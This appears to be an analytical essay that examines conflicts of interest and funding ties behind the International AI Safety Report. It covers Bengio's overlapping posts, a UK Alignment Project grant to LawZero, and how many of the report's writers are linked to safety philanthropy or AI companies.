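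By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's pledge was much smaller, at $1 million, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported. The UK AI Security Institute names 16 backers, counting itself:

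| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI; Anthropic; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services |
| Foundations, funds and investors | Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

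Coefficient Giving does not back the fund, but Schmidt Sciences does, and it also supports LawZero directly. Four of the fund's backers are companies whose products the Report covers. If the grants come from a common pool, as AISI's description suggests, then AI companies are paying for part of LawZero's work.

Bengio is one of seven expert advisers who, in AISI's words, "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The others include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. AISI announced the advisers on the day it opened the first round to applications.

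More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. The UK AI Security Institute says it checked each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, including LawZero's. LawZero's proposal covers two parts of Scientist AI: a method for tracking how trustworthy a piece of web data is, and a pair of components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them.

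The known details of the grant's size come from a written answer in the House of Lords, which *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) quotes and summarises. LawZero, not Bengio personally, gets up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. The grant is fairly large for this fund, since the whole £27 million split 60 ways would be £450,000 each. It is minor for LawZero, at around 3% of what donors had already given.

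According to the same answer, the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". That rules out the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped to choose his own project. The October 2026 question in the Lords also covered what interests the advisers declared and whether any of them stepped aside during the first round, but the minister didn't address that part. As Kahl points out, this doesn't mean that the advisers made no declarations.

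The timing matters more than the amount. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* set an application deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled results for November. Bengio's laboratory was therefore seeking money from AISI while AISI's staff were administering the report he chaired. A chair in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the institute. This raises a concern about independence from government and, to a lesser extent, from industry, but it reveals little about effective altruism.

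### Kahl's argument about overlapping roles

Peter Kahl, who writes the newsletter *Governing Silence*, argues that institutions can follow all their own rules without anyone asking how one person's posts affect each other. Officials who award a contract check it for conflicts of interest, grant panels judge applications, and the people who make an appointment ask whether the candidate is suitable. Kahl's main example is the Alignment Project. He doesn't accuse Bengio of anything, and says the open questions are for the institutions.

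Kahl asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is assigning, and not to assume that somebody else has already done so. He doesn't want a global supervisor of expert appointments, and he accepts that no British department could audit what Canada or the UN does.

Kahl's argument is stronger in the British case than he makes it. He writes about authority that different institutions have entrusted to one person, but all four of Bengio's British connections came from a single department. DSIT's Secretary of State appointed him as Chair, its officials awarded the contract to Mila, and AISI, then part of DSIT, gave him the advisory seat and LawZero the grant. DSIT could examine how these fitted together without coordinating across borders, and it may have done so in private. But when a peer asked for the conflicts assessment on the Mila contract, a minister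 replied only that the law required the government to confirm that one existed.

Kahl's argument has good replies, several of which he concedes. The advisers don't pick the grants, and LawZero faced hundreds of competitors in a process with outside reviewers. Bengio may have helped shape the fund's priorities before the call came out, in a way that suited his own laboratory. But the 60 winners work in fields as far apart as economics, cognitive science and learning theory, so the call doesn't seem to have been written for LawZero.

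No one hid the connection. When AISI announced the grants, it chose three projects to describe, put LawZero's first, and named Bengio as LawZero's founder. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives his LawZero post in the first line of his biography. Concealed conflicts are usually more worrying than disclosed ones. Still, AISI has not said whether Bengio left the room when the advisers discussed something that affected LawZero, and it could settle that question in a sentence.

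Bengio has a Turing Award and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. Governments wanted a chair whom other researchers and foreign ministers would listen to, and anyone of that standing in AI will have taken money from companies, foundations or both. Excluding everyone with funders would leave a short, unusual list of candidates. This is a good argument for appointing Bengio, but it does little to justify leaving his declarations unpublished. The UK government could easily publish them, and doing so wouldn't put off many candidates.

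How much the overlaps matter also depends on what each post allows him to do, and most of them are advisory.

| Post | When | What Bengio can do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Report | From November 2023; last documented term ended 31 March 2026 | Set the scope, choose the writers, decide the wording |
| Co-president and scientific director of LawZero | Since June 2025 | Direct the research and, with a co-president, run the organisation |
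| Alignment Project adviser | Since July 2025 | Advise on research priorities, with no say over individual grants |
| Head of the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Current in November 2026 | Lead the group's advice to the institute |
| Member of the EU AI Act's scientific panel | Current in November 2026 | With other members, advise on general-purpose AI and warn EU officials of serious risks |
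| Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Since March 2026 | Lead the panel's work jointly with Maria Ressa |

Bengio is also still an adviser at Mila. The Report was the only post where he could decide what an official assessment said. At the UN, he shares the chair and leads 40 members he didn't choose. The two chairmanships appear to have overlapped by a few weeks at most.

The Canadian post deserves more attention than Kahl gives it. Bengio leads the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and Canada is one of the two governments promising LawZero up to C$300 million. The sum is several hundred times the British grant, and the arrangement raises the same question about who checked whether his roles were compatible. No public evidence suggests that the advisory group took part in the funding decision.

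Kahl also raises the more speculative possibility of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which recognition tends to attract more recognition. When the UK government announced Bengio as Chair, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Later bodies may have relied on the British appointment in the same way, or each may have concluded separately that he was the best person available. Kahl says that outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

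One scientist helped to lead the Report, the UN panel and Canada's advisers, so if all three warn about the same risk, that is weaker confirmation than the same warning from three unconnected groups.

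## How many writers work for organisations paid by safety philanthropy

At least four of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition worked for organisations that get most of their income from safety philanthropy. The true number is probably seven, or 21% of the team. Three more writers worked for small organisations whose funding is unclear, and would bring the total to ten, or 30%, if they all qualified. Counting everyone whose employer has had even one grant from safety philanthropy, a much looser test, raises the total to 17, just over half.

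Nobody appears to have published such a count. The closest work is *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an attempt to trace who funds organisations that check on AI companies. It covers one of the writers' employers, SaferAI, but not the Report's writing team.

### How the count works

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists each member of its writing team with one employer or the word "Independent". The team had 33 members, made up of two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Bengio and his two advisers, Privitera and Mindermann, are not among them.

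The answer depends heavily on what it means for safety philanthropy to pay an organisation, so the count uses three levels:

- Majority funding: safety philanthropy supplies more than half of the employer's income.
- Some funding: safety philanthropy has made at least one documented grant to the employer, or to the writer's own unit there.
- No grant found.

The cutoff of half an organisation's funding is arbitrary, but a cutoff near that level separates organisations that would have to close or shrink drastically if these donors left from universities that might lose a researcher or two.

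Few of these organisations publish full accounts alongside their grants. This section therefore treats majority funding from safety philanthropy as confirmed if the employer's own statements support it, and as probable if large grants suggest it but the employer's total income is unclear. Funding from 2024 and 2025 matters most, because the team planned and wrote the edition between February 2025 and its publication a year later.

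The count leaves out personal links, such as earlier jobs and fellowships.

### The ten writers at specialist bodies

Ten of the 33 writers worked for nine small organisations outside the universities. Most of these organisations study AI's progress, risks or governance. Of all the writers' workplaces, these nine are the most likely to get most of their funding from safety philanthropy.

Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI and employs Anson Ho, is the clearest case because it publishes a list of its larger donors. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, most of its money comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving gave it $21.8 million between June 2022 and the end of 2025, about 93% of the total from listed donations in those years that have an amount. Coefficient Giving gave another $22.7 million in October 2026, eight months too late to affect the 2026 edition.

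Epoch has industry links too. Its list of clients and collaborators includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as well as DSIT, the department that commissioned the Report. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Epoch says that when it chooses projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Readers worried about Ho's employer have at least as much reason to examine these links as the philanthropic ones.

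The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Sam Manning works, is nearly as clear a case. Most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, according to GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*. That statement is undated but probably a few years old, since GovAI was still operating under another charity, Effective Ventures, when it was published. The large grants continued, with $2.5 million for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024* (2024), and another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). GovAI also said that it took no donations from for-profit organisations, which protects it from pressure from corporate donors but leaves it fewer alternatives to its main donor.

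Forethought, which studies how the world might handle a transition to superintelligent AI, employs two of the writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, its head writes that it mostly tries to raise money from "highly-aligned private donors". Such donors count as safety philanthropy, so Forethought counts as majority-funded by it, but the post doesn't name them and outsiders can't check who they are.

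The big foundations have a limited role at Forethought. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy both recommend it to donors in their networks, but Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences. The only named grant is $103,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, a small amount compared with the $4.1 million baseline budget for 2026 in Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). If the count required named donors, both writers would leave the confirmed group, halving it. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* describes an older grant of £278,488 for academic research on global priorities, but the count excludes it because it isn't clear that the Forethought Foundation is the same body as Forethought.

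Three more organisations probably get most of their funding from safety philanthropy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, employs Richard Moulange. Open Philanthropy awarded it £4 million over three years and offered to match what it raised elsewhere, up to another £3 million (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*). If CLTR used the whole offer, Open Philanthropy alone would supply £7 million, which would be most of CLTR's income over those years unless it received more than that from other sources. Some of the other money is also safety philanthropy, including $1.08 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. Part of the Open Philanthropy grant is for work on biosecurity rather than AI.

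Apollo Research, where Charlotte Stix works, tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving their developers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together committed about $4.6 million to it in 2023 and 2024. The largest grants were $1,535,480 for startup funding (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and $2,178,700 for general support (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research General Support*). Apollo was also one of 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

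Two weeks before the 2026 edition came out, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) named investors in its new product business and said that philanthropy would still pay for part of its research and governance work. Philanthropy therefore probably provided most of Apollo's funding while Stix was working on the Report, but it is much less certain that it has done so since.

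Malcolm Murray, one of the three chapter leads, works for SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $214,000 for SaferAI in 2022, $95,000 in 2024 and at least $200,000 in 2025. The money is Jaan Tallinn's, and the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls him SaferAI's primary funder. This is the weakest of the three probable cases, because the newsletter is unsigned and a primary funder can supply less than half of an organisation's money.

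SaferAI also has philanthropic and industry links through the same person, Tallinn, who was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies SaferAI rates. The newsletter reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism.

The remaining three organisations are the KIRA Center, Concordia AI and Telic Research, which employ Philip Fox, Kwan Yee Ng and Raymond Douglas respectively. It is unclear whether safety philanthropy funds any of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to them in its rounds from 2021 to 2026, but that doesn't rule out safety funding, because Tallinn gave money to LawZero without any grant appearing in the same list. These small organisations may depend on the usual safety donors, or they may be funded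 by contracts, government grants or donors with no interest in AI risk.

| Employer | Writers | Documented funding | Majority funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho | Coefficient Giving, $21.8 million (2022–2025) | Yes |
| GovAI | Sam Manning | Open Philanthropy, $2.5 million (2024) and $2.8 million (2025) | Yes |
| Forethought | Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar | Mostly unnamed private donors; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $103,000 (2025) | Yes, on its head's account |
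| CLTR | Richard Moulange | Open Philanthropy, £4 million plus up to £3 million in matching (2024); Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.08 million (2024) | Probably |
| Apollo Research | Charlotte Stix | Open Philanthropy, $1.5 million (2023) and $2.2 million (2024); Survival and Flourishing Fund, $643,000 (2023) and $251,000 (2024) | Probably, until January 2026 |
| SaferAI | Malcolm Murray | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $214,000 (2022), $95,000 (2024) and at least $200,000 (2025) | Probably |
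| KIRA Center | Philip Fox | No grant found | Unclear |
| Concordia AI | Kwan Yee Ng | No grant found | Unclear |
| Telic Research | Raymond Douglas | No grant found | Unclear |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are recommendations, and a few may never have been paid. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund warns that Tallinn might not complete a grant that proved too difficult or slow to arrange. Epoch's records match the fund's figures. Both list $600,000 from Tallinn and a total of $646,000 for the 2026 round.

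Most of that $646,000 came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, who joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round. An organisation with grants from both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may therefore have fewer separate donors than it seems.

### Universities, think tanks and public bodies

Of the other 23 writers, 14 worked for universities and seven for research institutes, think tanks or public bodies. The remaining two, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, are listed as independent, so they have no employer to check. Independent writers can still have links to safety philanthropy. Epoch's donor list shows that a Girish Sastry, presumably the same person, gave $100,000 for robotics research in December 2025. The count excludes this donation because the money went from a writer to someone else's employer.

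None of the universities is likely to get most of its income from safety philanthropy, because they have student fees, state funding and research grants from many sources. Inria and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employs Nicole Wheeler, are public bodies. These employers could still count at the "some funding" level. Ten of the 21 writers worked for an institution on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recipients. The table gives the largest single grant to each institution.

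| Employer | Writers | Largest listed grant since 2021 | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | 1 | $4 million (2024) | "Safe AI for Humanity" |
| University of Cambridge | 1 | $1 million (2021) | David Krueger's research group |
| University of California, Berkeley | 1 | $898,000 (2021) | Andrew Critch's work at a centre for AI safety research |
| Stanford University | 2 | $400,000 (2024) | Erik Brynjolfsson's work on the economics of AI |
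| University of Toronto | 1 | $346,000 (2022) | A prediction platform for social science |
| University of Oxford | 2 | $311,000 (2025) | The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 1 | $244,000 (2022) | The Laboratory for Social Minds |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 1 | $223,000 (2023) | Max Tegmark's group |

Most of these grants are poor evidence of a link to the Report. Tallinn's support for Brynjolfsson, an economist, has no obvious connection with the work of Rishi Bommasani or Nestor Maslej, who are at the same large university. The Toronto platform isn't about AI safety. If the table included institutes attached to universities, it would also include Harvard, because the fund lists $700,000 for a team at the Wyss Institute there studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. That grant is very unlikely to have influenced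 Conor McGlynn's contribution to the Report.

The Oxford grant deserves more attention because the unit that received it works on the Report's subject. So do the grants to a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which were worth $522,000 in 2023 and $141,000 in 2025. The Report lists Ben Bucknall and Patricia Paskov under Oxford and Jessica Newman under Berkeley, without naming their departments. They have a meaningful link to safety philanthropy through their employer if they belong to these units. Otherwise, they are in the same position as the Stanford writers.

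Mila, which employs Shalaleh Rismani, one of the four core writers, is an AI research institute, not a whole university. Tallinn's $4 million grant to Mila is the largest in the fund's list to any of the writers' employers. It also adds to Bengio's known links, because it came while he was chairing the Report. The money wasn't for the Report, but it was more than three times the combined value of Mila's two government contracts, and an institute has reason to care about a donor who gives that much.

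The remaining 11 writers worked for institutions that don't appear in the fund's list: Harvard, Inria, the British agency, Princeton, Iowa State, Stony Brook and Maastricht universities, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the Alan Turing Institute, the think tank Demos and the Carnegie Endowment. The results for this group come from one fund, so grants from Coefficient Giving, Longview or Schmidt Sciences could raise the total for "some funding". The increase probably wouldn't matter much, because most grants to large universities reveal little.

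### How far the share moves

| What counts as a link | Writers | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority funding, confirmed | 4 | 12% |
| Majority funding, confirmed or probable | 7 | 21% |
| Those seven, plus Mila | 8 | 24% |
| Those eight, plus the writers at Oxford and Berkeley | 11 | 33% |
| Any listed grant to any part of the employer | 17 | 52% |

It would be correct to say either that an eighth of the team works for organisations dependent on safety philanthropy or that half works for organisations that have taken its money. The first figure excludes CLTR, Apollo and SaferAI, which probably do depend on these donors. The second counts grants to people whom the Report's writers may never have met.

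Seven of 33 is the most useful figure for judging dependence, because it includes only the writers whose employers would probably be in serious trouble if the donors left. Three more writers work for organisations whose dependence is unclear, but being small and working on AI is not enough reason to count them. Seven is too many to call these links rare, though the other 26 writers far outnumber them.

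A headcount doesn't account for differences in the writers' roles. Nine people had senior roles as lead writers, chapter leads or core writers. Only two of them worked for specialist bodies, and neither was a lead writer. Murray was at SaferAI, which probably gets most of its funding from safety philanthropy, and Fox was at KIRA, for which this is unclear. In the larger writing group, eight of 24 worked for specialist bodies, and six of those eight had employers with confirmed or probable majority funding from safety philanthropy. The links were more common among people with narrower roles, which weakens the argument that the donors' grantees controlled the drafting. However, the published list doesn't show who wrote which pages, and a specialist can shape a short passage on an obscure topic more than a lead writer does.

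### The trend since 2024

The earlier teams had fewer writers at specialist bodies. For the interim report of May 2024, the UK government listed 17 writers, including the scientific lead. One worked for Epoch AI, one for the KIRA Center and one for Concordia AI. By January 2025 the team had grown to 30, and the UK government listed two people at Epoch, two at KIRA, one at GovAI and one at Concordia. The table classifies each organisation the same way in every edition. "Highest possible" assumes that all the unclear organisations get most of their funding from safety philanthropy.

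| Edition | Writers | Confirmed | Confirmed or probable | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 17 | 1 (6%) | 1 (6%) | 3 (18%) |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 6 (20%) |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) | 5 (28%) |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | 33 | 4 (12%) | 7 (21%) | 10 (30%) |

The share of writers at organisations with confirmed or probable majority funding from safety philanthropy roughly doubled between the two full editions. The teams are small, with each person accounting for three percentage points in the 2026 team and nearly six in the interim team, so the difference between the two earliest teams means very little. The rise to 2026 is more substantial because it came from several appointments at several organisations.

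The increase also came almost entirely from new people. Twenty of the 33 writers in 2026 had not been on the January 2025 team, and six of those 20 worked for specialist bodies: Davidson, Hadshar, Moulange, Stix, Murray and Douglas. Only two of the 17 people who left had worked for such bodies. The shift was already visible in the October update, which had a smaller team. The UK government listed Murray and Stix among its writers. Murray and Fox stayed on for the November update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025).

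The count may have risen because Bengio and his lead writers had come to prefer people from these organisations, but there are at least two mundane explanations as well. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope, so the team needed fewer specialists in subjects such as bias and copyright, and relatively more in the risks that safety philanthropy pays people to study. Coefficient Giving also doubled its spending on AI safety between 2024 and 2025, so it was funding a larger part of the whole field by the time the team came together. The rise in the count doesn't show what share a fair selection would have produced.

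A writer's listed employer can also leave out a link to safety philanthropy. The January 2025 edition lists Ben Garfinkel under the University of Oxford, but GovAI names him as its director, with the final say over its decisions. GovAI's statement is undated, so it doesn't prove that he held both posts while writing. If he did, four of the team's writers, or 13%, were at organisations with confirmed majority funding, and the rise to 21% in 2026 is smaller than it appears.

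Changes of role also affect the comparison. Privitera, of the KIRA Center, was lead writer in 2024 and January 2025, then an interim lead for the October update, and appears in the 2026 edition only as an adviser and consultant. Adding him and Mindermann to the 2026 team would put 11 of 35 people at specialist bodies, or 31%, almost the same as before. Privitera's departure from the writing team matters more for seniority, because the person in charge of drafting no longer came from a specialist body.

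## Writers' earlier jobs, fellowships and personal grants

The 2026 edition's two lead writers and three chapter leads all appear to have had a job, fellowship or grant from safety philanthropy, though the only evidence for one of them is a seminar listing. Only one of the five, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, has an employer that probably depends on these donors. The four core writers, who rank below them, have no confirmed personal or employer link. Across the whole team, 21% have an employer link, and including personal links raises the linked share to at least 36%.

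A personal link here means a past or present job, fellowship, research affiliation or grant from a safety donor, or from an organisation that relied heavily on such donors. Each link needs a public source. Writing a paper with somebody or speaking at their conference doesn't count. The same rule applies to links with companies that develop general-purpose AI.

### Mindermann and Privitera

Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera directly follow Bengio in the UK government's author list for the January 2025 edition. Mindermann was its scientific lead and Privitera was its lead writer. Both then advised Bengio on planning the next edition.

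In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Mindermann $36,982 to top up his income as a doctoral student at Oxford, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). He hoped to roughly double his stipend of £15,000 a year so that he could compromise less on things like housing and health care and get more research done. His co-supervisor was Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, then a team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

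Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant, knew Mindermann from his own time at the Centre for Effective Altruism and thought Mindermann had run projects such as the EA Newsletter well. Habryka was "not currently very excited" about GovAI's work, but he backed the grant partly because he trusted the judgement of Nick Bostrom and other researchers at the institute. Mindermann had worked on an effective altruism project as well as receiving the movement's money, which reached him through people who knew and trusted each other. Such ties can spread a shared outlook without any donor asking for it.

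DeepMind paid for part of the same doctorate. His old research group's page, OATML's *Sören Mindermann*, lists Oxford and DeepMind as co-funders, and a later biography, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*, lists only Google DeepMind. Neither mentions the Long-Term Future Fund, so a reader needs both the biographies and the grant records to see that his outside funding came from industry and from effective altruists.

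Mindermann's publications are better evidence of his opinions than either grant. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which he co-wrote in 2023 with Bengio and others, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Bengio and his scientific lead had therefore published the same view of these risks. That would be a reason to ask about a shared prior outlook even if Mindermann had never received a grant.

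Privitera founded the KIRA Center, a Berlin policy institute whose funding is unclear. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, has a profile page, *Daniel Privitera*, on its website, but the page doesn't explain his role there, if he has one. He might be an adviser or might once have given a talk, so the profile alone isn't enough to count as a link.

### The lead writers of 2026

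The November 2025 Key Update and the 2026 edition both list Stephen Clare as "Independent". He now oversees research processes and programmes at GovAI. GovAI's page is undated, so he may have joined after the 2026 edition came out.

Stephen Clare, the lead writer listed as independent, previously worked at Founders Pledge and then at the Forethought Foundation, where he helped with *What We Owe The Future*, a book by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. His profile on a copy of the Effective Altruism Forum lists both jobs. He has also worked for the UN's development programme and for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Judging by the published CVs, he has had more jobs in and around the effective altruism movement than any other senior member of the team.

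One can't tell from that career what he thinks about a given policy. In October 2023, seven months after Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Clare published a post called "Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics". Going by the title, he and Bengio disagreed at least about tactics.

Carina Prunkl is the doubtful case among the five. Oxford Podcasts describes a seminar in January 2020 by "Allan Dafoe and Carina Prunkl, Future of Humanity Institute". The institute studied existential risk and relied heavily on safety donors, but the affiliation follows both names and might apply only to Dafoe. A later Utrecht University biography, *Dr. Carina Prunkl*, doesn't mention the institute, though it lists a fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and work with the UK Ministry of Defence and a UN crime research institute, among others. She probably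 held a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, so she counts as a probable link, but a weak one, because the seminar took place six years before the edition appeared and the institute no longer exists.

### The chapter leads

Maksym Andriushchenko has the most significant personal link on the team. On 7 January 2026, less than four weeks before the edition came out, his employer announced that Coefficient Giving was giving $1 million for his AI safety research. He had joined in September 2025 and was still building his group, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026), so the money matters a great deal to the group.

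He was presumably discussing the grant with Coefficient Giving while he worked on the Report. Nothing suggests that this affected the text, and most of the drafting must have been finished by January. Still, a chapter lead was waiting for, or had just received, a large sum from the biggest donor in the field he was assessing, and the Report's contributor list doesn't mention it. The grant also raises the loosest employer count from 17 writers to 18.

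Fellowships from Google and Open Philanthropy had earlier supported Maksym Andriushchenko's doctorate, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. He has also done safety work with OpenAI and Anthropic, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to *Maksym Andriushchenko*, a profile by the foundation Schmidt Sciences, which lists him among the researchers in its trustworthy AI programme. Whether the companies paid him is not public.

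Ben Bucknall is listed under the University of Oxford, where he is a doctoral student. Until recently he was also a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at AISI, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He also has a meaningful link through his employer, because he belongs to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford unit with the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. Earlier, he was an intern in David Krueger's safety lab at Cambridge, according to the Initiative's *Ben Bucknall*.

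Bucknall's post at AISI also raises the question of independence from government. AISI's staff run the Report's secretariat, and he advised the UK government on managing AI risk, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ben Bucknall*. Risk management takes up a third of the Report's main chapters. The post may well have made him better at working on the Report, but it brings him closer to the sponsoring government than the affiliation "University of Oxford" suggests.

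Murray, the third chapter lead, spent eight years at the research firm Gartner, where he became chief of research for risk and audit, and was then affiliated with GovAI from August 2023 to August 2024, according to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*. He joined SaferAI in September 2024. Safety donors may have paid for his move into AI, but they didn't train him, because he already had a long career in corporate risk.

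### The core writers

The biographies of the four core writers look quite different. Conor McGlynn worked in EU affairs in Brussels and held scholarships at the Wilson Center in Washington and at Tsinghua University (Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, *Conor McGlynn*). Shalaleh Rismani is a postdoctoral researcher at McGill whose topics range from robot ethics to safety engineering (Mila, *Shalaleh Rismani*). Philip Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University and works at KIRA, according to his two-sentence biography at Tech Policy Press (*Philip Fox*), which doesn't list any earlier jobs.

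Nestor Maslej was an analyst at several start-ups in Toronto before he joined Stanford, according to Rise of AI's *Nestor Maslej*. At Stanford he managed the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chaired the Index from 2019 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*. Clark's role links the Index to Anthropic but doesn't link Maslej himself to the company.

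| Person | Role | Personal link to safety philanthropy | Link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindermann | Scientific lead, 2024 and 2025 | Long-Term Future Fund grant, 2019 | DeepMind funding for doctorate |
| Privitera | Lead writer, 2024 and 2025 | Unclear | None found |
| Clare | Lead writer, 2026 | Founders Pledge; Forethought Foundation; GovAI | None found |
| Prunkl | Lead writer, 2026 | Probably the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020 | None found |
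| Andriushchenko | Chapter lead, 2026 | Open Philanthropy fellowship; $1 million from Coefficient Giving | Google fellowship; work with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Bucknall | Chapter lead, 2026 | GovAI | None found |
| Murray | Chapter lead, 2026 | GovAI affiliation | None found |
| Rismani | Core writer, 2026 | None found | None found |
| McGlynn | Core writer, 2026 | None found | None found |
| Maslej | Core writer, 2026 | None found | None found |
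| Fox | Core writer, 2026 | Unclear | None found |

### The share of linked writers

At least seven of the other 24 writers have links to safety philanthropy. Six already count through their employers, and the seventh, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has links of both kinds on her CV. The count includes no CVs for the remaining 17, so the true number may be higher.

| Group in the 2026 team | Employer link, confirmed or probable | Employer or personal link | AI-company link |
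|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers and chapter leads (5) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Core writers (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing group (24) | 6 | At least 7 | At least 1 |
| All writers (33) | 7 (21%) | At least 12 (36%) | At least 2 (6%) |

Without Prunkl, the total is 11, or a third of the team. The true figure is probably higher than 12, because the count leaves out the careers of 17 people in the writing group, several of whom have worked on AI risk for years.

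When only employers are counted, links to safety philanthropy are more common among people with narrower roles. When earlier careers and personal links are included, they are most common among the most senior people. Bengio, not safety philanthropy, chose these people, and most of their links are to organisations they had left or to affiliations that may have been unpaid. But a critic can fairly point out that nearly all the people with the most control over the drafts, after Bengio, had passed through the same few institutions.

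GovAI is the most common of those institutions. Five of the 33 writers have been there: Clare, Bucknall, Murray, Kasirzadeh and Sam Manning, who works there now. Mindermann also spent time there. A common workplace is arguably better evidence of a shared outlook than a common donor, because colleagues read and discuss each other's work, while most grantees of a foundation never meet. It is still weak evidence. Clare and Maslej have both been at CIGI, for example, but one would not expect that to show in the Report.

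### Links to AI companies

No writer in 2026 was listed under an AI developer, but Kasirzadeh had a job at one. The Report lists her only under Carnegie Mellon University. She is also a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to her PhilPeople profile and a biography from 2025 or later by the Neubauer Collegium, a research centre, so the job probably overlapped with the writing. A current salary from a company whose models the Report covers is a more direct interest than most of the philanthropic links above.

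The same biography lists a GovAI affiliation, a 2024 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences and a seat on the steering committee of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability where many researchers are sceptical of the AI safety field. Her opinions would be hard to predict from these links.

Among the 11 people in the first table, six have a confirmed or probable personal link to safety philanthropy and two have a link to an AI company. Those two have links of both kinds, as does Kasirzadeh, so the company links don't bring in a separate group of people to balance those with philanthropic links. Technical researchers in this field tend to take money from whoever offers it, and the companies and safety donors often want the same people.

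The comparison probably understates industry's involvement. Foundations usually publish their grants, but a company that pays a researcher for a few weeks of testing rarely announces it, so the link tends to become public only if the researcher mentions it.

Grant records are also incomplete, so "none found" doesn't mean that a person never had a grant. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025. But in one reporting period that ended in April 2023, 52 recipients asked the Long-Term Future Fund to leave them out of its public report, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The fund paid 327 grants in that period, so this was very roughly one recipient in six.

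### What a past fellowship can show

An old grant shows how someone entered the field. Mindermann's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund ran out around 2021, based on the fund's estimate that it would last two years, and no one has reported that he had any continuing obligation to the donor. The fund cannot reward or punish him now, because EA Funds has closed it and launched a Transformative AI Fund instead (EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

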